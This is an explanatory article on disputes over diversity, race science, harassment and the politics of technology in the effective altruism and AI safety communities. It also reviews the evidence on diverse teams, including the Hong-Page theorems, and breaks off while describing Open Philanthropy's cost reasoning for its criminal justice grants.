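# Race, Gender and the Politics of Technology in the AI Safety and Effective Altruism Communities

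## The communities involved and what they disagree about

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with given money and time. AI safety is research and policy work to prevent severe harm from capable AI systems, above all from misuse and loss of human control. The two share many members and much of their funding. Since about 2009, people in and around them have argued over how openly to address racism, sexism and the politics of technology. The debate covers harassment complaints, quarrels over invited speakers, a feud with the neighbouring field of AI ethics, and what AI safety groups should say, or avoid saying, to politicians.

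### How the communities arose

EA grew out of moral philosophy and charity evaluation. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* traces it partly to Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people are obliged to relieve extreme suffering when they can do so with little sacrifice. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that achieve the most per dollar, started in 2007. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a substantial part of their income, followed in 2009. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when 17 people voted on a name for a new umbrella charity and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA). CEA runs EA's main conferences, its online forum and a Community Health team that handles complaints.

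Effective altruists (EAs) characteristically practise cause prioritisation, which means ranking problems by how much good an extra dollar or hour would do on each. Global poverty was the most popular cause in the movement's early years. More members later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and turned to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. By 2022 about a third of EA funding went to these concerns. Ranking problems means ranking racism and sexism too, and critics have often interpreted a low ranking as indifference.

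The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 as an offshoot of the blog Overcoming Bias. Its members study errors in human reasoning and how to reason better, and many of them worried about AI long before the subject was widely taken seriously.

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), raised the founding concern of AI safety, that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals of its own. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) credits the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning that concern into an engineering agenda. Its problems included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and the difficulty of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.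 According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, the phrase "AI safety" used to mean things like making sure self-driving cars don't crash.

AI ethics is research on harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) gives the typical example of a system that refuses women the credit card limits it would grant to men with identical qualifications. The field draws on older studies of technology and society, and it grew when AI systems already in use began to do visible damage. Its two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, both date from 2018.

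### Shared people and money

Some scholars treat EA, the rationalists and AI safety as one community because they overlap so much. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) says that rationalists and effective altruists make up a large part of the people working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

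Shared funding ties the groups even more closely. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave heavily to longtermist projects through his exchange, FTX, until it went bankrupt late that year. The largest funder today is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave roughly $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, the next largest on the 2025 list, moved about $60 million. These figures are best guesses from public information. Coefficient Giving has also set aside $175 million in 2026 for work that GiveWell recommends, so Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune supports a good deal of both the anti-poverty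 and the AI work.

When one funder is this large, its view of what counts as AI safety largely determines what people are paid to study. The scholarly chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* describes philanthropy in this area as unusually focused on technical rather than social issues.

Fewer people now identify with both communities, though. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay by a worried sympathiser, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which used to give general advice on doing good, now focuses on AI. A complaint about "EA" may therefore be directed at people who have never called themselves effective altruists or no longer do.

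### Why AI ethics and AI safety grew apart

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted in 2022 that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had learned that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) thinks the quip is exaggerated but truer than one would like.

The communities disagree partly because they diagnose problems differently. If a hiring program turns down qualified women, an AI safety researcher is likely to see a badly specified objective, because the designers wanted good decisions but told the program to imitate past ones. An AI ethics researcher is likely to ask why the past decisions looked as they did, who chose to automate them, and whose interests the program serves. Roytburg and Miller summarize the contrast as control versus justice. The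 two diagnoses are compatible, but they lead people to work in different departments and pursue different remedies.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the deeper disagreement partly to how likely each side thinks it is that AI will become impossible to control. Most people in AI safety think such systems will come eventually if the technology keeps developing, while many in AI ethics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. These estimates affect how each side sees the other's priorities. People who dismiss the danger can see money spent on it as money taken from those whom AI is already harming, while people who think it is real can see a career spent on credit scoring as a distraction from a much larger threat. The two sides also differ in moral outlook. People in AI safety tend to prioritise the greatest number of people, including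 future generations, while people in AI ethics prioritise those who carry the heaviest burdens now. The paper describes these differences to correct caricatures, and stresses that many people fit neither camp.

Personal mistrust intensified the dispute over ideas. Critics described AI safety as an insular group, mostly white, male and highly educated, whose members fear extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to affect them. People in AI safety replied that their critics were insulting them rather than making arguments. The dispute became front-page news in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Several AI ethics researchers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers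 and away from harms the industry was already causing.

There is little evidence on whether attention to one set of problems takes attention or resources away from the other. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the AI safety side, cites a review of 2023 in which attention and resources for AI ethics rose after that spring's headlines about extinction. He also cites an experiment in which people who had read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on AI ethics problems. These findings count against the idea that public concern about AI safety simply displaces concern about AI ethics. They are weak evidence about grants, where a funder may be dividing a fixed budget.

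Institutions have kept the fields apart as much as hostility has. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how AI safety researchers built an intellectual world largely outside the universities. They publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts. Roytburg and Miller measured the separation in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, sorting papers and authors by each field's vocabulary and then looking at who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed inside one group, far more than chance would produce. This figure should be read with some caution because 51% of the authors in that network had used terms from both fields, and the study left out preprints.

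A second count suggests that papers are much more likely to leave out the other field than to attack it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other field. Of these, 95.4% fell under "disengagement", while 32 papers were attempts to discredit the other side and 59 were attempts to build common ground. "Disengagement" includes papers on narrow technical problems that simply never mention the other field, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are deliberately ignoring it.

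### The politics of technology

AI ethics inherited the idea that a machine can be political from the study of technology. Many engineers find this odd at first. The usual source is Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which defines "politics" as arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. Party politics is only a small part of this.

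He described two ways in which technology can be political. First, a design can settle a dispute in a community, often before anyone notices the dispute. Second, some technologies seem to require, or at least suit, a certain social order. Opponents of nuclear power, for instance, argued that it needs a centralised and authoritarian state.

Winner's best example of the power of design is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but its price of more than $50,000 meant that only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Nobody had plotted these effects, and Winner likewise attributed the buses and buildings that shut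 disabled people out of public life more to long neglect than to anyone's active intention.

"The politics of technology" is the idea that the design, ownership and deployment of technology distribute power. For AI, that means asking whose records a system learned from, who owns the computers it runs on, and who has to live with its decisions. A lending model can shut out Black applicants even if none of its makers intended it to. The idea applies to researchers as well. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that shaping discourse about the AI industry "is itself a form of power". People in AI safety also fear that a few powerful actors will use AI against everyone else, though they are less likely than their critics to describe that danger in terms of race or gender.

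### Four questions that get run together

People in these disputes often answer one question and believe they have answered another. At least four are in play:

1. Membership and treatment: should the communities change who joins, who gets hired and funded, and how they handle sexism, racism and harassment in their own ranks?
2. Permitted speech: should forums and conferences turn away some views or speakers? The hardest case is race science, claims that human races differ by heredity in intelligence or character, used to rank them.
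3. The scope of AI safety: is discrimination by AI systems part of the field's subject matter?
4. Public politics: should organisations take open stands on racism, sexism and the distribution of power, or keep to a message that left and right can both accept?

The organiser of an AI safety conference might enforce a strict harassment policy, pay the fares of researchers from poorer countries, and still think that biased hiring software is a problem for other researchers. These views are consistent, because the question of who belongs to the community and how they are treated is separate from the question of which problems it should study.

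The disagreement over what counts as AI safety is about priorities, so a definition alone won't settle it. On the simplest account, AI safety is any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on biased software. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this account appealing but in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. *The soul of EA is in trouble* shows why. Its author cares about the moral value of the long-run future, and says that making AI less racist "doesn't really cut it in those terms".

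### The main episodes by date

- 2009: arguments on LessWrong about gender and how members write about women
- 2014: the first EA Survey
- 2017: a long EA Forum debate on diversity and inclusion
- August 2020: an EA group in Munich cancels a talk by the economist Robin Hanson
- December 2020: the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's disputed departure from Google
- December 2021: Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's critique of existential-risk studies
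- November 2022: the collapse of FTX
- January 2023: Bostrom's apology for a racist email from the 1990s
- January 2023: an anonymous critique of EA as homogeneous and hierarchical
- February 2023: TIME's report on alleged sexual harassment and abuse in EA
- March 2023: the pause letter and the AI ethics reply
- April 2024: Gebru and Émile Torres's paper on "TESCREAL", their acronym for seven ideologies they trace to eugenics
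- June 2024: the row over speakers at Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley
- Summer 2024: a post in the EA Forum's *Diversity and inclusion* topic urges EA to condemn race science
- February 2025: Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute and drops bias from its remit
- July 2025: a US executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government
- March 2026: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety
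- August 2026: a survey of 93 researchers across both fields, by Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*

### The main positions

Advocates of diversity argue that a narrow group overlooks risks and drives away talent, so doing the work well requires broader membership and fair treatment. Defenders of the chosen causes reply that money and time should go where they do the most good, and that racism and sexism, however serious, are usually not the top priorities by that standard. Critics who follow Gebru and Torres object to existential-risk thinking itself, which they believe brings old racial and gender politics into plans for the future.

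Some researchers who work between the fields count discrimination among the harms that AI safety exists to prevent. Defenders of open inquiry want the communities to judge claims on the evidence, even when the claims offend. Their opponents answer that giving race science a platform makes it more respectable and signals to some members that they are unwelcome. On public politics, some argue that AI safety needs the support of people who already care about injustice, while others argue that talking about race and gender would drive away conservative allies it needs.

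## The case that these communities need more diversity to do their work well

Advocates of diversity in EA and AI safety mostly argue that a narrow membership makes it harder for these communities to achieve their own aims. Someone can accept this argument without ranking racism or sexism high among the world's problems.

### Missed talent and shared blind spots

Kelly Witwicki, an animal advocate, argued in a long 2017 EA Forum post that EA was losing talented people. *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA* (Wise, 2025) lists the post among the community's major discussions. Witwicki had met people with strong analytical skills, relevant graduate degrees or years of experience running non-profits who had left EA, or never joined, because they disliked its culture. By inclusion she meant choosing people for the right reasons, not welcoming everyone. EA was meant to attract people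 who want to do the most good, but she thought the people it attracted were also young, white, male, technically minded and overconfident.

Each extra requirement reduces the number of suitable candidates. If the right motives and abilities are as common in women as in men, a group with seven men for every three women is missing four suitable women for every ten members.

In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer*, a set of unattributed interviews from 2020, several people described how a community can lose capable people. One had been asked "what are you doing here?" at EA events, including one where they were a speaker. Another described a snowball effect in which a group whose members are alike attracts more people like them, until it may be unable to recruit anyone else. A third thought that communities confuse "who's good" with "who's similar to me". In a group that prizes confrontation,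 people who go quiet in an argument do badly, and nobody finds out what they had to offer, because the group mistakes its own style of arguing for ability. These accounts are good evidence that EA has put off capable people, but they don't show how many, or whether comparable fields put off fewer.

A more ambitious argument is that diversity improves a group's judgement. About ten anonymous effective altruists, most of them working on existential risk, made it in *Doing EA Better* in January 2023. They thought the movement worked hard at training individuals to reason well but neglected the make-up of the group. They nicknamed the typical member "Sam", a white man in his twenties or thirties who studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university and reads a narrow range of blogs. Even if every Sam reasons carefully, they can all make the same mistake because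 they start from the same assumptions.

In most fields, people eventually discover a mistake of that kind when, for example, a drug fails its trial or a bridge cracks. People who study human extinction get almost no such feedback, so an error they all share can last for decades. The ten also complained that EA had ignored whole disciplines, such as disaster risk reduction, whose members had spent years on similar problems.

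*Doing EA Better* offered the collapse of FTX as evidence that EA needs more diversity. The economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone involved with the exchange's own charitable fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since FTX fooled professional investors too. But an earlier warning supports the case. Before the collapse, someone entered an EA criticism contest with a piece warning against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires. The writer used a pseudonym for fear of career damage, and won nothing. EA had a dissenter but didn't listen. Recruiting different people will improve a group's judgement only if they can disagree without risking their livelihoods, so *Doing EA Better* gives as much attention to funding and hierarchy as to demographics.

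In 2022 other members made the case with examples from global health, where it is easier to link people's backgrounds to their results. One example came from outside EA. In October 2021 only 49% of Māori in New Zealand had received two doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with 72% of everyone eligible. That August the government had begun giving more money to Māori health providers, which ran mobile clinics in campervans and held mass vaccination days. Between early October and early December, Māori vaccinations rose by 54.7%, twice the national increase. Some catching up was to be expected anyway, because the government had opened vaccination by age group and many Māori became eligible late.

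Their other example was Suvita, an EA-backed charity that promotes childhood vaccination in India through text messages and through the villagers others go to for news. One of its founders, Varsha Venugopal, grew up in India and thinks this helped her to understand the local politics and the parents. The charity's designers also had evidence from a randomised trial, so not all the credit is due to her background. Still, both cases show how background can help, because an insider knows why people are turning down a service that looks obviously good to outsiders. Such knowledge is local, though, so it is easier to see what a mother from Bihar adds to a vaccination charity than to a forecast of when AI will outperform people.

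### What the arithmetic of averaging proves

Believers in the wisdom of varied groups often cite a piece of mathematics, the diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page presented. Several people guess a number, and the group's answer is the average of their guesses. Then:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the guesses

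The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 8, 9 and 16. Their average is 11, so the group is off by 1 and its squared error is 1. The individuals are off by 2, 1 and 6, so their squared errors are 4, 1 and 36, which average 13.67. The guesses are 3, 2 and 5 away from their own average, so the squared distances are 9, 4 and 25, and the variance is 12.67. Subtracting the variance from the average individual squared error gives the group's squared error, 13.67 − 12.67 = 1.

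The theorem holds for any set of guesses. Because variance is never negative, the group's squared error can't exceed the average of its members' squared errors. That is a good reason to average people's forecasts instead of picking one forecaster at random.

Both terms on the right depend on the same guesses, so changing a guess to increase the variance usually changes the individual errors too. More variance therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the error on the left, even though the variance is subtracted. The table keeps the true value at 10 and changes only the third guess.

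| Guesses | Group's average | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 13 | 10 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0 |
| 8, 9, 16 | 11 | 13.67 | 12.67 | 1 |
| 8, 9, 22 | 13 | 49.67 | 40.67 | 9 |

In this example, the group does worse as its variance grows, because the third person's estimates become more extreme. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that Page made this mistake in a lecture, where he said that a crowd goes badly wrong only when its members are like-minded. A crowd whose members disagree widely can also be badly wrong on average. Page was more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warned that choosing the three people who differ most makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

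Variance does help if individual accuracy stays the same. Suppose two forecasters both guess 12 when the truth is 10. Each has a squared error of 4, and so does their average. If someone who guesses 8 replaces one of them, the newcomer is just as inaccurate, but the average is now correct. The argument therefore supports looking for people who are about as accurate as the present members but wrong in different directions. Election forecasters can check for this against past results, but people forecasting human extinction can't. This lack of feedback makes shared errors dangerous and also makes it hard to tell which newcomers would correct them.

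In the theorem, "diversity" means the spread of people's estimates, not their demographic mix. A man and a woman who took the same degree and read the same blogs may give the same estimate, while two brothers may give different ones. One contributor to 80,000 Hours thought that variety of thought and variety of race and gender were both important but "at best weakly correlated". Another wanted more historians, economists and people with experience of politics. A third was more worried about age and political views, and counted 19 members on the left for each one on the right in a 2017 survey.

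Demographic variety can still be useful indirectly. The contributor who described confrontational groups favoured it, though not as the best way to collect perspectives. This person thought that a serious effort to recruit by race and gender, which are easy to see and count, forces a group to deal with people who don't share its habits, and so to notice those habits. This is a reasonable guess about how organisations learn, but the theorem doesn't support it.

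### A model of diverse problem-solvers

Hong and Page are better known for a 2004 paper, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". It is about solving problems rather than guessing numbers, the subject of the averaging theorem. Their model has a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one of them is best. From a given starting point, each problem-solver either moves to a better solution or gets stuck. Group members take turns until they are all stuck at the same solution.

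Romaniega gives a small example with four solutions, A, B, C and D, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The first solver can get from A to B and from C to D, but gets stuck at B. The second can get from B to C, but gets stuck at A and C. From a random starting point, the first solver averages ¾ and the second 11/16, so the first is better. Two copies of the first solver still average ¾, since both get stuck at B. The first and second together always reach D, because the first can get from A to B, the second from B to C, and the first from C to D.

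The general theorem compares a group drawn at random from a large pool with a group of the best individual performers. Under Hong and Page's assumptions, there are always group sizes at which the random group does better. This result depends mostly on the assumptions. Nobody ever makes a solution worse. Even the best solver sometimes gets stuck, and for every solution short of the best, someone in the pool can move on from it. The pool also contains unlimited copies of each solver, so the "best" team consists of many copies of one person, who together do no better than that person alone. Romaniega gives the example of a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao, who in this model would do no better than one.

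In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the paper's arguments "fundamentally flawed". She showed that the theorem as published was false because it failed when two solutions had equal value. If B and C were equally good, one solver might move the group from B to C and another might move it back, and the group would never reach the best solution, D. She also thought the corrected theorem had "no mathematical interest and little content".

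Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that a simple tie-breaking rule would repair the theorem. Romaniega answers that such a rule can only choose between B and C, but the problem is that nobody can reach D. The theorem does hold if someone can always make a real improvement, but then the conclusion does little more than restate that assumption. Romaniega also proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", by assuming that one member of the diverse group sometimes makes things worse and that a disagreement ends the discussion. This shows how easily changing the assumptions can reverse the result. The opposite theorem is no better as evidence about real groups, since Romaniega chose its assumptions too.

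The model still supports the modest conclusion that a team gains more from someone who can make progress where everyone else is stuck than from another person with the same skills as its best member. An AI safety group with twelve machine-learning engineers and nobody who has drafted a regulation should probably hire its thirteenth member from a government department. The model gives no reason to think that people chosen at random, or for their race or sex, will have the missing skill. It also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when they see it, which people working on existential risk often do not.

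### What experiments on groups have found

Advocates also have experimental evidence. Witwicki cited a finding that a group's intelligence depends only moderately on that of its members, and that mixed teams score higher than all-male or all-female ones. The research behind such claims began in 2010, when Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups that did well on one task also did well on others, much as psychologists do with individuals and IQ. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a 2025 study of pairs, summarises their results. Across 192 groups of three to five people, a single factor accounted for about 43% of the differences in performance. Groups scored higher on it when members took turns in conversation more equally, when they were better at reading other people's emotions, and when more of them were women.

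The result about women was "fully mediated" by social sensitivity, meaning that the share of women made no further difference once the researchers had allowed for how well members read emotions. On this evidence, a group should look for people who read others well, whether they are men or women. That skill is hard to measure. The usual test asks people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes, and most healthy adults score so near the top that it may not distinguish well between them.

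Woolley and her colleagues have replicated their findings several times. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, from the same line of research, found that the eyes test predicted group scores equally well whether people met in person or worked online. Other researchers have had less success. *High-performing teams*, a 2024 paper, found no significant link between a group's score and its share of women, social perceptiveness or turn-taking. The correlation with the share of women was −0.17, but with only 29 groups, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

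*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled eight samples with 857 groups to test whether the group factor predicts performance on other tasks. It found a moderate correlation of 0.26, with a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.40, though several of the samples had no control for members' individual intelligence. The correlation is evidence on whether group intelligence is a useful idea, but not on whether adding women raises it.

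The wider research on teams is just as mixed. *Diversity and team performance*, Georgia Ray's review for the 2017 EA Global conference, found no clear overall effect in either direction. Ray attributed this to two opposing effects. Diverse teams have more friction, because people more easily trust and understand those like themselves, but they also bring more information, which ought to help with creative work and hard problems. A few months later, she became much less sure of this benefit after finding that the evidence on creativity and decisions was also mixed. Even where diversity helped, it mattered less than good communication or a shared sense of the goal.

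Witwicki had cited only the benefits from Ray's review, and readers objected. She answered that EA's members could overcome the friction because they care so much about correcting their biases. Perhaps they could, but nobody had tested it. She had also cited figures showing that companies with the most ethnically diverse staff were 35% more likely to beat their industry's median performance. She acknowledged that these are correlations, and successful companies may find it easier to recruit widely.

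Random assignment avoids that problem. *Do diverse teams work better?* (Contreras, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) followed two cohorts of master's students at the London School of Economics, who sat in seminars of about 16 and were split at random into teams of four. In seminars with a higher share of women, students were more likely to earn top marks, especially women who were native English speakers. In the small teams, a higher share of women made non-native speakers more likely to feel heard. But 80% of these students were women, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding a few women to a group of men. It also measured how individuals fared, whereas a group of forecasters wants to know whether its joint answer will improve.

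This evidence gives much less support than advocates often suppose to the argument that diversity improves a group's judgement. It barely weakens the argument that these communities are losing talented people. If a capable researcher leaves because colleagues keep mistaking her for a visitor, that is a loss even if mixed teams do no better than uniform ones.

### What inclusion costs

Witwicki's post ended with dozens of proposals. Some would take almost no money or time, such as using plain language with newcomers and not interrupting people. Others would take much more, such as a full-time diversity officer, a mentoring scheme and a harassment policy that organisations enforce. The most contentious proposal was that people should lower their estimates of men's competence and raise their estimates of women's, especially on first meeting, to offset the opposite bias. She admitted that this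 would be unfair to the occasional man who described himself accurately.

In the discussion that followed, one supporter wrote that a fairer community would bring "pure benefits" to women, people of colour, and disabled and trans people. The journalist Kelsey Piper objected to the phrase, replying that inclusion takes work. Mentors give up time and energy, she wrote, and writing standards of conduct can take weeks, is emotionally exhausting, and keeps people from other valuable projects. She had seen social justice groups fail to rank their demands, ask too much of everybody, and lose good members who had little time or money to spare. Piper supported inclusion, but wanted EA to treat it like any other way of doing good and start with the measures that achieve the most for the least effort.

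Witwicki answered that nobody had denied the costs, and that the disagreement was over whether the measures were worth them. The supporter accepted that the measures needed ranking, and explained that "pure" had meant only that the same work would bring these benefits on top of the ones Witwicki had listed. The supporter also made an argument, which they admitted was speculative, for ranking inclusion much higher. The argument was that prejudice against one group may make people more indifferent to others, so a movement that wants humanity to care about animals, and perhaps one day about conscious machines, has a stake in strong habits of treating people equally.

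Ranking the measures requires some idea of what works, and EA organisations have a little experience to draw on. Wise, whose role at CEA grew into its Community Health team, reports that some organisations had more diverse staff after they advertised more widely, reworded their job listings and approached candidates personally. Several found that hiding applicants' names in the early rounds made no apparent difference to who got through. One kept its hiring rounds open until suitable candidates from under-represented groups had applied, but stopped doing so after its programmes had struggled with understaffing for a long time. Between 2017 and 2022 Wise also interviewed women who knew four especially homogeneous organisations from the inside, and in most cases couldn't tell whether any useful change had followed. None of this was a controlled trial, but it supports Piper's point that the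 measures differ greatly in cost and in what they achieve.

It also matters who does the diversity work. Organisations often ask their few women or ethnic minority staff to sit on the diversity committee or become the diversity officer, which takes them away from the work they were hired to do. One 80,000 Hours contributor thought that if a group believes it needs more diversity, the work should be divided according to the group's present make-up. In most EA organisations, white men would then do most of it.

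Another contributor thought that if EA failed, the most likely cause would be the social justice movement branding it as toxic, and wanted visible progress on race and gender partly to guard against this. A commenter under Witwicki's post disagreed, arguing that such critics would never be satisfied and that trying to please them would give them a veto.

### The argument from fairness

Part of the case for diversity doesn't depend on better performance. An employer who passes over a good applicant because of her race has wronged her, even if the person hired does the job equally well. Many people who care about diversity in EA probably care primarily for this reason, and cite research on team performance because their audience values measurable results.

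Before turning to performance, *Doing EA Better* also argues that it is unfair for a small and uniform group to make major decisions about humanity's future when the poor of the Global South would suffer most in almost any catastrophe. This objection is about authority, and it would still apply if the group's forecasts were perfect, because people who bear a risk have a claim to some say in how others manage it.

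To compare charities, GiveWell has to decide how much saving a life is worth relative to raising a family's income, and whether a small child's life counts for more or less than an adult's. It used to take the median view of its own staff. In 2019 it paid for a survey of people in Ghana and Kenya like those its charities serve. Respondents valued preventing a death 1.7 times as much as the median staff member did. They also valued the lives of children under five above those of older people, while the staff median was the reverse. The survey had serious flaws, and some respondents may have said what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear, but GiveWell still moved its weights somewhat towards their answers. In 2020 it gave 60% of the weight to the views of its donors, who presumably have no more experience of village life in Ghana than its staff do.

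The survey gave some of the people affected a small say without changing who worked at GiveWell, whereas hiring can change who works at an organization without giving the people affected a say. A Ghanaian economist who joins an AI safety institute in London may improve its work, and has every right to fair treatment there, but nobody in Ghana chose her to speak for them. People who want the public to have power over decisions about AI will need surveys, elections or laws as well as a more diverse staff.

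Effective altruists disagree about how much weight to give unfair treatment within the movement. Those who judge actions only by their results count it as one harm among many, and compare it with the deaths that might be prevented with the time and money needed to address it. One commenter in 2017 thought it unseemly for altruists to spend any of the movement's effort on benefiting its own members. Others think an organisation owes its applicants and staff fair treatment regardless of such calculations, much as it owes its staff their wages.

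## The case for keeping attention on the chosen causes

Many effective altruists believe that racism and sexism do great harm but don't want their movement to spend much on fighting them. Most of them argue that the same money does more good elsewhere. Some also worry that political quarrels make people reason badly, or that one faction would use rules written in the language of social justice against everyone else.

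### Racism and the next dollar

Effective altruists usually rank problems by how much harm they do, how few people are working on them, and how much progress extra money or work would bring. Racism in rich countries is a large problem, but governments, charities and protest movements already put great effort into reducing it, and nobody has found a cheap and reliable way to do so. Malaria kills mostly young children in poor countries, and protecting someone with a net costs about five dollars. People who worry about extinction argue similarly that very few people work on preventing it and that everyone who might ever live has a stake in the result.

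EA Forum members debated this in 2020, soon after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd. The member who opened the debate, a non-white person living in a mostly white country, wrote that EA had been fighting a form of racism from its earliest days. The member argued that people born in poor countries die of diseases that a small sum would prevent, and that rich countries would not tolerate this if they treated everyone as equals whatever their colour. On this view, sending money across borders is itself a response to racial injustice. Another participant added that racism probably helped to cause the poverty, through colonial rule and the indifference that followed it.

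The first writer found this argument compelling but a little insular, since it answered every question by returning to malaria nets and AI. The writer therefore sketched how someone who had already decided to fight racism at home might use EA's methods. They would compare direct programmes, campaigns to change attitudes, and lobbying, and estimate what each achieves for its cost. The writer searched quickly for randomised trials and found only one that seemed relevant, a small study of diversity training for police recruits. To illustrate the method with invented numbers, the writer supposed that £10,000 might pay for training in 20 personnel departments, and that 100 people might then get jobs they would otherwise have missed. That would be a bargain at £100 a job.

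One respondent, who belonged to both EA and the social justice movement, was content to conclude that malaria nets should still be a priority. They expected any serious calculation to put nets far ahead, at least for donations, which can go anywhere. They also thought that anti-racist and anti-colonial ideas support the same conclusion, because those movements are ultimately fighting for food, shelter and medical care, which are needed most in poor countries. Careers are harder to redirect, and someone else pointed out that a person with Martin Luther King's gifts would do more good fighting racism than working on malaria or AI.

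Others thought the usual ranking undervalued racism. A cause that millions of people have just taken up is hardly neglected, but it may be close to a tipping point, when extra help could achieve more than usual. Racism may also make it harder for countries to cooperate against existential risks. Nobody in the debate estimated how far these two points could raise racism in the ranking.

The respondent who favoured nets also wanted effective altruists to spend some of their spare time learning how race, gender and class shape inequality, much as they already study cognitive biases. The two positions are compatible because the ranking only concerns where to send the next dollar. A dollar spent on a campaign against police brutality can't also buy a net, but dealing properly with a complaint of racist abuse within EA diverts very little from fighting malaria. The ranking does matter for expensive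 measures, such as a full-time diversity officer.

### Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, spent years funding the kind of cause that the argument ranks low. It gave about $200 million to reduce imprisonment in the United States, then spun off the programme because it thought the money would do more good abroad.

Open Philanthropy had chosen criminal justice reform mainly because it looked winnable. Its 2014 write-up, *Criminal Justice Reform*, explains that policy experts saw a rare opening, with state budgets tight, crime falling and conservatives newly interested. More than two dozen states had passed reforms since 2007. The problem was also very large, with about 2.2 million people in prisons and jails. One in nine black men aged 20 to 34 was behind bars, compared with one in thirty of all men that age.

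Race became more prominent in the programme after Chloe Cockburn began running it in 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform Strategy* lists "a sophisticated analysis of race and racial justice" among the qualities it looked for in grantees, on the grounds that people with such an analysis tended to understand mass incarceration better. But the programme measured its success by how much it reduced imprisonment, so its record is only indirect evidence about what money can do against racism.

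Open Philanthropy judged these grants against simply giving cash to very poor people. A 2019 post, Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, sets out the reasoning. It assumes that doubling anyone's income for a year does them the same amount of good, however rich they are. Income per person was about $34,000 a year in the United States and about $290 among the people who received cash from the charity GiveDirectly. So $34,000 could double one American's income for a year, or, after about 10% for overheads, the incomes of some 106 recipients:

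$34,000 × 0.9 ÷ $290 ≈ 106

A dollar therefore did roughly 100 times as much good for the recipients, so a grant to help Americans had to produce at least $100 of benefit per dollar to be worth making. Open Philanthropy called this the 100x bar. It valued sparing someone a year in prison at $50,000, and a year in jail, where most inmates are still awaiting trial, at $100,000. It would therefore pay at most $500 to avert a year in prison and $1,000 to avert a year in jail, before allowing for the chance that a campaign would fail or that others deserved part of the credit.

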